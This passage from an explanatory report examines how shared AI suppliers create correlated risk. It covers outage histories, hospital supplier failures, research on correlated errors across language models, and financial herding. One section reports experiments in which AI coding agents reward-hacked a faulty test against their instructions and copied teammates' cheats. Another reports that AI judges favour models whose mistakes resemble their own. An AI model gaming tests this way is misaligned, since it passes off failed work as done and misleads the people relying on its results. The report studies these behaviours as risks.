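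The file was an input to a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Of the big infrastructure outages, this one is the closest to an AI failure, but the model was specialised, and it never received usable input, so its scoring was not at fault. The outage disrupted general-purpose AI, which had no part in causing it.

Sites running on an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but every visitor received a bot score of zero. Sites that had chosen to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people. A hospital with a fallback for outages would not have switched to it, because nothing appeared to be down.

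### How AI services themselves go down

OpenAI has published explanations for several of its outages. On 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update on its rented GPU servers restarted a piece of network software. According to OpenAI, the restart conflicted with another program and cut many servers off from the network. The disruption lasted more than 15 hours, and at its peak about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly, so its engineers had to reinstall the software on them.

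Most requests still succeeded at the worst point, so this event was milder than the outages in the ten-hospital example, where a hospital either has service or does not. If attempts were independent, a program that tried each request up to three times would fail less than 2% of the time at a 25% failure rate. In practice, attempts a few seconds apart may well reach the same broken server.

Retrying can also prolong an outage for other users. On 3 February 2026, a configuration change stopped many people from logging in to ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) reports that repeated attempts overloaded other systems and slowed the recovery in one region, which took nearly three hours. If a share f of requests fails and software repeats each request until it succeeds, the average request needs 1/(1 − f) attempts, so traffic rises by a third at a 25% failure rate and doubles at 50%. When the original problem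 is a shortage of working servers, the extra traffic makes more requests fail, which adds more traffic.

An outage can also look different to different customers. On 2 June 2026, an internal service at OpenAI used up a shared system's capacity by opening too many connections to it. OpenAI (2026) reports that API requests became slow, ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, and Codex, the company's coding tool, rejected requests with a message saying that the customer had sent too many. A software firm that received this message would probably have looked for the fault in its own program.

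Seven weeks later, another outage began one layer further down, at an infrastructure provider that OpenAI (2026) does not name. On 23 July, the provider's automatic system extended routine network maintenance to devices it should have left alone, and traffic in and out of one region failed. OpenAI's engineers began moving requests to other regions about an hour later, and by late morning the services had largely recovered. Then the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks activated in more regions and dropped traffic there too, prolonging the disruption to six hours and 42 minutes in total. The outage began with maintenance, unlike the Interim Report's scenario, in which a denial-of-service attack disables an AI API.

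Two days later, a faulty configuration caused a 51-minute outage. Engineers restored the previous version, but OpenAI (2026) reports that a bug in the deployment system let the faulty one return automatically. Users lost service for another 34 minutes.

Each of the five outages began with a routine change to software, settings or network equipment. None began with an attack, and the model itself did not break in any of them. Single points of failure can therefore lie in the systems around a model. Companies check new models carefully before release, but a change to a login system can make every model unavailable at once.

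Login is a common weak point. On 20 April 2026, ChatGPT had problems for an hour and 42 minutes, mostly in South America, India and Europe, and some customers also could not log in to Codex or the developer platform (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) describes a similar outage eight days later. For 78 minutes, people could not reach the Claude website and the API had trouble checking customers' credentials. The outage also affected the version for government customers. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* (2025) describes an earlier incident that disrupted the website, API and coding tool together for more than two hours.

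Using several models from one developer is not the same as having several suppliers, because the models can all fail at once. On 23 November 2026, requests to all of Anthropic's current models produced errors at the same time. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) quotes the company's updates, which list the models but do not give the cause. Engineers deployed a fix within 18 minutes, and the tracker recorded a return to normal an hour later. Some outages are narrower. One in March 2026 affected two models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic attributed it to slow network communication between parts of the system that serves them, in an explanation reproduced by the tracking site Pingoru (2026).

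An outage affects customers who rely on the same service to run their models, whether or not they use the same model. If two companies run copies of an open-weight model in separate data centres, a network fault at one does not affect the other. But customers who use different models from one developer can all lose access at the same time if they rely on that developer's service. A survey that recorded only which model each hospital used would therefore be a poor guide to which hospitals might lose service together.

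### How often this happens, and how far it spreads

The assumption that a supplier is down 1% of the time is about right for Claude. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 99.17% uptime for the API and 98.82% for the website over the previous 90 days. On 26 August, it listed 99.46% and 99.36%. The API figures amount to about 18 hours of downtime in the first period and 12 in the second.

A service that is down 1% of the time can be down on many more than 1% of days. If those 18 hours came in outages of an hour and a half each, they could have affected 12 days out of 90, or about 13%. The 1% in the example is probably too high for a hospital that can wait until the next morning for its letters, and far too low for one that needs an answer within minutes.

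The government version did much better, with uptime of 99.92% in the period to June, or less than two hours of downtime, and 100% in the period to August. The April outage could account for most of that downtime. Anthropic does not explain the difference on its status page, but a separate service with fewer users could well avoid many of the faults that affect everyone else, even though the April outage affected the government version too.

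Microsoft's records are better evidence of how far faults spread. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its answers. Another 20% came from infrastructure problems, such as faulty servers. Wrong model settings and operational mistakes, such as badly directed traffic, caused the rest.

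About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address to which customers' programs send their requests. Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign that Microsoft contained its faults well, and it is the strongest evidence against the idea that a fault in an AI service normally spreads everywhere. But one endpoint can serve many customers. The study also covers only incidents graded 2 or 2.5 on Microsoft's scale, which runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. An outage of the whole platform would presumably be graded 0 or 1, so the 96% figure applies to ordinary serious faults and is weak evidence about the rare ones that the International AI Safety Report warns about.

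An older study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AI services at Microsoft took longer to repair than its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. Incidents in the AI services took 72% longer on average to bring under control. People, rather than automatic monitors, were the first to report 38% of them, compared with 14% for other services. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably explains some of the gap. In the later Microsoft study, automatic monitoring caught about 74% of incidents, but the two studies cover different services and kinds of incident, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

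Chen and colleagues also found that in 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service was running but its output was invalid. Users often noticed these incidents before the monitors detected them. In a hospital, the first person to notice might be a doctor who happens to read the letter carefully.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, seven large organisations had outages. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, give the details:

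- **11 November:** Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide. The company blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer.
- **13 November:** A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- **16 November:** A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments, and a system outage at United Airlines delayed departures.
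- **17 November:** Apple had an outage after an internal update, Marriott's customers had trouble signing in, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified information during maintenance.

The US government said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack was involved, and the companies agreed. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. No organisation named a general-purpose AI model as the part that failed.

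Seven outages in a week are weak evidence of a common cause unless one knows how often such outages normally happen. If organisations of this size together had two newsworthy outages a week on average, all independent, a week with seven or more would occur about once every four years. That rate is only an illustration, and the true rate is hard to establish because journalists report small outages more readily when large ones are already in the news.

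AI may have contributed indirectly to one of them. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart properly afterwards, and that this had happened at the NSA. If so, the four-step argument leaves out a form of correlated failure. Organisations that share no AI supplier, or have none, could still have outages in the same week because AI had found a flaw in software they all use.

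The Microsoft outage also interrupted Copilot, the company's AI assistant, along with email and Teams, its program for messages and meetings. An office that lost Copilot that day also lost the tools its staff would have used to work without it. McNeal (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors*, reports that Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 failed for most requests, so a customer could have a working model without access to the documents it needed. Two days later, on 13 November, a separate problem affected Claude's website and API, and a customer could have the documents but no working model.

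### What outages have done to hospitals

Some of the worst recent outages in health care involved suppliers that most patients had never heard of. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which passes insurance claims and prescriptions between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, disconnected the systems to contain the attack and took weeks to restore the main ones. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a portal that did not require a second identity check.

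Many hospitals could not get paid, though they could still treat patients. In a survey by the American Hospital Association the following month, 94% of hospitals reported financial damage, and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in approval for treatment. UnitedHealth put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion. No general-purpose AI model was involved, but the failure closely matches the structure described in the warning, with thousands of organisations depending on one company and no quick replacement.

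On 19 July 2024, by contrast, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand over the following days. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The crashes were caused by an error in how the security software read the update, and again no general-purpose AI was involved.

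The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. The losses were so high because large organisations used CrowdStrike on machines they could not do without, such as check-in computers and hospital workstations. Market share alone would have been a poor guide to the damage. The same is likely true of AI, where a model that handles a small share of all requests could handle a large share of the urgent ones.

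How long the damage lasts also depends on where the fault is. CrowdStrike's faulty update was on customers' own machines, so withdrawing it did not get them working again. An API outage is more likely to be short, because once the developer repairs the API, customers' programs can usually start working again without on-site repairs. If hospitals run open-weight models on their own computers and all install the same bad update, each hospital has to repair its own machines.

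Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego checked which hospital online services stopped responding during the CrowdStrike failure. They found disruptions at 759 US hospitals, about a third of those they could observe. Roughly a fifth of the disrupted services were ones that staff use directly in patient care. The method cannot show whether any patients were harmed, and some disruptions may have had other causes.

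A shared supplier's failure has contributed to at least one death. In June 2024, a ransomware attack disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result was among the factors in a patient's death. General-purpose AI was not involved, but the case shows that hospitals cannot always safely fall back on slower methods, because the delay itself can harm patients.

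### How much hospitals and infrastructure depend on the models

For an AI outage to cause similar harm, hospitals would have to use the same service for work that cannot wait. The available figures do not show whether they do. According to the US health department, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, but this does not measure dependence on general-purpose models. Predictive AI estimates, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate, and usually relies on specialised models. Many of these can run inside the hospital's own records system, so an outage at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop them.

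Market concentration would be a poor substitute for such a measure. If a tenth of a country's hospitals used one model to sort emergency patients, an outage could kill someone even if the market looked competitive.

Power grids, water companies and emergency services are harder still to assess. The grounding of flights in November 2026 showed that a fault in one network can stop a national service for hours, but not that such services depend on general-purpose AI. The existence of Claude for Government shows that public bodies are customers, but its uptime figures do not show whether they use it for urgent work.

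None of the outages at OpenAI or Anthropic described here has a documented link to an injury or death. Since the outages were frequent and several lasted for hours, this is some evidence that hospitals did not yet depend on these services for urgent care. The evidence is limited because the developers' accounts cover error rates, affected products and repair times, but not the effects on their customers' customers. If a doctor waited an hour for a summary of a patient's history, the hospital might record the delay as a slow computer. Investigators at King's College Hospital could connect a death to Synnovis because everyone knew that the laboratory was down and which patient was waiting for a result. When a program relies on a model through several layers of other software, staff may not know which company's service has stopped.

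## Shared flaws: many systems failing in the same way

A flaw in a model's answers can last for weeks because, unlike an outage, it doesn't stop people's work or show up on status pages. Suppose a developer updates its model overnight, and the new version sometimes leaves a blood thinner off the medicine list in a discharge letter. The next morning, every hospital whose software uses the model sends out letters with that omission, though neither the hospitals nor the software firms have changed anything. The letters read as well as before. A pharmacist who spots a missing drug will probably correct it by hand, without knowing that pharmacists in other cities are doing the same.

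The Interim Report lists flaws, vulnerabilities, bugs and biases in dominant models as possible causes of simultaneous failures. All of them can do damage even while the service is running.

Hospitals that use different models may still face the same flaw, because developers train their models on much the same text and with similar methods. If only one model leaves blood thinners out of its letters, a hospital can solve the problem by changing supplier, but that won't work if every model leaves them out.

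### What a second opinion is worth

A hospital might try to catch such mistakes by asking a second model the same question and comparing the answers. Suppose each model is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% of 10%, or 1% of cases. Error correlation measures how far the real overlap exceeds that figure. If each model is wrong in a share p of cases, and both are wrong in a share j, then:

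error correlation = (j − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The result is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that are always wrong on the same cases. The table shows outcomes for 1,000 cases, 100 of which the first model gets wrong.

| Both models wrong | Error correlation | First model's 100 errors that the second also gets wrong | First model's correct answers that the second gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
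| 1% | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 30 | 70 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 1 | 100 | 0 |

With an overlap of 5%, the second model is wrong in half of the cases where the hospital needs it. Staff may well think the check has improved, because false alarms have fallen from 90 to 50. Two models that always make the same mistakes never disagree, so a hospital that counted disagreements would conclude that both were excellent.

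### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists were worrying about shared algorithms before chatbots became popular. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if every field contains the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan examined whether a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong with it.

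In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or buy a ranking from a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. If both buy the ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiter would instead judge the remaining candidates independently, and might correct a mistake in the algorithm's ranking.

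Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The results below use the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, in which a ranking is less likely if it puts more pairs of candidates in the wrong order.

| Average value of the person a firm hires | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
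|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both buy it, each ends up with 6.18, less than the 6.21 it had with its recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

They prove that the effect is possible at any level of recruiter accuracy, under two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in each must on average be better than the second. A firm that chooses second must also do better, on average, if its rival has used a less accurate ranking. The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the recruiters. If one firm uses it, the other does better with a recruiter, whose ranking is independent. As the algorithm improves,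 its accuracy eventually makes up for the lost independence, and the second firm does equally well with either. At that point, both firms would still be better off if neither used the algorithm, because a rival that uses a recruiter leaves better candidates for the other firm.

The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which in this example is less than half a percent. The loss also occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, buying the algorithm is no longer always a firm's better response to its rival, and above it both firms gain from sharing. Later theory supports the view that such losses are limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan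 has also become a sceptic. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that several common objections to monoculture fail and that the others are not decisive.

A hiring market is a poor guide to hospital letters, however, because two firms cannot hire the same person, so a firm gains from disagreeing with its rival. Hospitals that treat different patients do not compete in this way, and if a shared model is more accurate than the alternatives, each hospital has fewer errors on average. The danger is that the remaining errors all occur at once or all affect the same kind of patient.

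### Who gets the wrong answer everywhere

If one employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, they can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses similar software, the next application may fail for the same reason. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the first tests of whether this happens. Bommasani later joined the writing group for the Interim Report.

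One measure of shared failure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, independent errors would coincide 1% of the time. If both are actually wrong 5% of the time, the ratio is 5.

To test the effect of shared training data, they trained simple models on German credit records and US census data to predict such things as whether someone was a good credit risk or had health insurance. The models for the different tasks learned either from the same people or from different people drawn from the same population. The average error rates were nearly identical, but the models with shared data generally failed the same individuals more often. Testing each model separately would have missed this difference. Comparing racial groups also revealed little of it, because the models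 were failing the same individuals rather than the same groups.

Tests of shared foundation models gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues expected that systems built on one image model, CLIP, would fail the same people more often than systems trained from scratch. Instead, the systems trained from scratch were the most alike in whom they failed. They had seen only the experiment's celebrity photographs, and the researchers suspect that they all picked up the same quirks from this narrow collection. CLIP had learned from a far larger set of images. A shared model can therefore reduce shared errors when the alternative is training every system on the same small dataset.

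*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) extended this work to deployed systems. It again found people whom every system failed, and improving individual models mostly did not remove this pattern.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models allow such comparisons on a much larger scale, because developers test them on the same public questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

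On the first leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time, but the average was 60%. On the second, most questions had nine wrong options, and the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design matched more often, but so did accurate models with nothing obvious in common. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

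If two models are both wrong on 50 cases out of 1,000, the 60% figure means they give the same wrong answer on 30 of them, and a second-opinion check would miss those errors. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, the check would miss only three or four.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the twentieth power) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so the 20% figure overstates how many were unfairly rejected. In a fuller simulation in which each firm could hire only one person, firms made their worst hires when they all used the same model. But applicants who found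 jobs got ones they liked better on average, because the favoured candidates could choose among offers from many firms.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether better models make more similar mistakes. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

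Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 81% + 1% = 82% of cases. If two models with that accuracy are both wrong on 5% of cases, they are both right on 85% and agree on 90%. Their agreement is then 8 points above the 82% expected from independent models, out of a possible 18, which gives 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, the same as the error correlation in the table. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for how confident each model is.

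One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Progress may therefore not solve the problem, because better models make fewer errors but a second model is less able to catch the ones that remain.

The similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model by Meta. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from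 other families, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

These two studies used models that are now old, but later measurements show much the same thing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. If k judges have an average correlation r, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

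With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. A hospital that replaced its best model with a majority vote of several models could therefore make more errors.

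Choosing models for their diversity has not helped much so far. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse sets of models with other sets of similar ability. It measured how much more often than chance the models in a set gave the same wrong answer, on a scale that goes up to 1. The diverse sets scored only 0.014 lower, and the uncertainty range included zero. In principle, there should be room for improvement. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many equally accurate models can reach different conclusions about the same person, though ordinary training often fails to produce that variety.

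### Hard questions and common blind spots

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object to the measurements by Kim and by Goel because models may fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard, just as two students can fail the same exam question without copying. Garg also co-wrote Kim's paper. They reanalysed the data with a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

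In the 10% example, suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions are easy and both models always get them right. On the other 200, each model is wrong half the time, independently of the other. Each model is then wrong on 100 questions, and both are wrong on a quarter of the 200, or 50. The overlap is 5% and the error correlation is 0.44, although the models have no flaw in common.

The new method also has a weakness. It rates a question as hard when many models get it wrong, so it counts a blind spot shared by every model in the comparison as difficulty. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the excess agreement almost vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest, and that the data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

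If a hospital uses two models, the second misses half of the first one's errors whichever explanation is correct. The explanation matters a great deal, though, if the hospital is thinking of adding more models. With the 200 hard questions, ten models would all be wrong on only 0.2 questions in 1,000. Suppose instead that every model gets the same 4.7% of questions wrong and that all other errors are independent. Each model can still be wrong 10% of the time, and both models in any pair 5% of the time, but ten models would all be wrong on 47 questions in 1,000.

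Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that how often pairs of models fail together does not determine how often a larger group does. Chen therefore measured group failure directly in 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading ones of June 2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change the measured rate.

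Chen's most useful result for hospitals is that models were more likely to all get a question wrong when they had no answer options to choose from. On a set of 130 difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked the models to write their own answers. Every model got the same ten questions wrong, or 12.7% of the 79. With options, a large group will usually include a model that guesses correctly. A model writing a discharge letter has no options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests may make joint failure look rarer than it would be in a hospital.

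### Biases and security weaknesses

Some shared flaws are visible only across many outputs. The Interim Report gives the example of image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which reproduce demographic biases in their pictures of occupations, personality traits and places. A single hospital leaflet with a picture of a male surgeon is not a mistake. But if hospitals across a country use the same generator and nearly every surgeon in their leaflets is a man, the pattern may affect who considers becoming a surgeon, and no hospital will notice the pattern by looking at its own leaflet.

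Bengio uses the example to show how a bias in one dominant model could spread through many sectors. But the two generators come from different companies, so the example is better evidence that separate models can share a bias. Text models seem to have a similar problem. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a paper on writing about climate change, describes research in which models from different families converge on a narrow range of content, and finds some support for using specialised models to counteract this.

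An attacker can choose when to exploit a security flaw, which makes the coordinated attacks in the 2025 Report's scenario possible. Ordinary errors at ten hospitals might be spread over a month, but an attacker could exploit the same flaw at all ten on the same afternoon. Attackers also gain more from finding a flaw in a model that many organisations use, so a popular model may attract more attempts to find one.

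Attacks made for one model can work on others, so a different model is not always a safe alternative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, lists such attacks among the threats that remain when a company combines models from several vendors. Corrupted training data is another of these threats if several developers have collected the same text.

Models can also put the same weakness into the software they write. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a test in which nine models from several vendors made broadly the same coding errors. A hospital that uses no AI service could therefore have the same security hole as its neighbour if a model wrote part of both their appointment systems, and the hole would remain even if the model were switched off.

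Mixing models helps somewhat. In one experiment the paper describes, a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as independent errors would have allowed. The paper recommends measuring how correlated the models' errors are after every update, since models that make different mistakes now may later make the same ones.

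### How a fault can spread between agents

AI systems can fail in the same way without any contact between them. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a fault in it instead of doing the task properly.

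Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test cases, and to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer required to pass the faulty test.

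When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could all read a file of one another's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the file, 34% of the agents that then saw that code still cheated.

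Vaid built networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network cheated on purpose. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents did not post warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but it stayed at 12% when they did.

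The experiments are good evidence that a fault can spread within a group of agents that share their work, at least in programming. They are much weaker evidence about separate organisations, because agents at two hospitals, for example, normally have no shared file where they can see each other's work. The cheating also faded quickly when the connection between agents was weaker. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on the next problem 39% of the time, compared with 32% for an agent whose predecessor had seen no cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

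The choice of model mattered too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most experiments used copies of a single model, so cheating would probably spread less easily among agents from several developers.

A shared supplier could still connect hospitals that have no contact with each other. If one software firm's agents maintain the letter-drafting programs of 50 hospitals and keep their code in one place, a bad shortcut that passes the firm's tests could spread among the agents and reach every hospital in the next update. Vaid did not test this scenario, which requires contact only between the firm's agents.

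### Whether different prompts and human checks break the link

The main objection to this argument is that no two organisations use a model in quite the same way. They write different instructions, add their own documents, sometimes retrain the model on their own data, and have people check the results. A flaw that appears in one hospital may therefore never appear in another. Bengio partly accepts this, since customising an open-weight model can remove a flaw.

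Vaid's experiments show that a small change in instructions can greatly change how agents behave. When agents working alone read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty file and did not see the sentence. Two software firms using the same model could therefore get very different behaviour because one included a harmless-looking sentence.

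The wording of the prompt seems to matter less in other tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, often with different versions of the prompt. In six of the models, the differences between versions accounted for up to 11% of the variance in the errors. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. By the formula for AI judges, 30 different models with a correlation of 0.59 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. A new prompt can probably change a model's behavior more easily than it can correct a factual error.

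Retraining a model may reduce shared failures more than prompting, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Bommasani and colleagues adapted a language model to four tasks in several ways. The systems failed the same groups most often when the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a small final layer. Adjusting less than 0.1% of the model's own parameters reduced these shared failures about as much as adjusting all of them. The experiment used a 2019 model and compared results only for men and women, so it is weak evidence about hospital letters, but it suggests that even limited customisation can make a difference.

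Human checks work better against flaws that rarely cause errors than against flaws that often do. Suppose doctors catch 80% of faulty letters. If an update causes one faulty letter at each of ten hospitals, the chance that all ten get past the doctors is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in 10 million. If it causes 100 at each hospital, about 20 get past the doctors at each one, and the chance that a given hospital sends out none is practically zero. The checks prevent 80% of the harm, but all ten hospitals still send out faulty letters in the same week.

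Those doctors would also have caught about 800 faulty letters, so someone would very likely notice the pattern if the hospitals shared their findings. Sharing a model is an advantage here because one report to the developer can lead to a correction for every hospital, whereas ten different flaws in ten models would each have to be discovered separately.

The 80% figure assumes that doctors spot the model's mistakes as well as they spot any others. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* gives some reason to doubt this. It compared dermatologists with AI systems on the same cases and found that the dermatologists' errors partly predicted where the systems would fail. Doctors may therefore be least likely to notice a mistake in the cases that are hard for every model.

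## Finance: many institutions acting on the same model

A shared model can do damage in a financial market even when all its advice is good. If ten banks follow the same sound advice to sell a bond, each sale lowers the price for the others. Hospitals that follow the same sound advice about blood thinners don't reduce its benefit for each other's patients. Economists use the term "herding" for many market participants making the same trades or lending decisions at the same time.

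The Interim Report illustrated this danger with a bank scenario, which the 2025 Report dropped. Bengio cites *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* by Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2021, reference 577) for the claim that similar AI systems could synchronise institutions' decisions. For the example of banks that share one model, he cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023, reference 2).

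In its only sentence about banks, OpenAI's report supposes that several of them use GPT-4 to think about risks in the economy and accidentally make correlated decisions. OpenAI offers no data, and the banks in its example use the model only for advice, not for trading. Still, the company was describing a drawback of its own product, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

Daníelsson and colleagues give a full argument, but about a different kind of AI. They wrote the first version in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. By AI they mean a program that pursues a fixed objective, and their examples of widely shared systems are BlackRock's Aladdin and RiskMetrics, which measure portfolio risk. Extending their reasoning to general-purpose models is plausible, but the Interim Report does so without comment.

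### How sensible sales can add up to a crash

According to Daníelsson and colleagues, institutions whose AI systems use the same public data and measure risk in the same way will be "surprised in the same way" by bad news. Their systems update and sell together. The price falls, and investors who bought with borrowed money may have to sell too, which lowers the price again.

Suppose ten banks hold the same company's bonds, and the company publishes disappointing but ambiguous results. Each bank asks an AI model whether to sell $10 million of its bonds, and the model has a one in five chance of recommending the sale. The bond price starts at $100 and drops by $1 for every $10 million sold.

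A hedge fund also holds $100 million of the bonds and has borrowed $76 million to buy them. Its lender caps the loan at 80% of the bonds' value, so the fund doesn't have to sell unless the price falls below $95. At $95, it has one dollar of its own for every five dollars of bonds. If it then loses another dollar, it has to hold five dollars less in bonds. The price fall has already removed one of the five, so the fund must sell the other four.

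| | Ten independent models | One shared model, same answer for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that sell | 2 | 2 |
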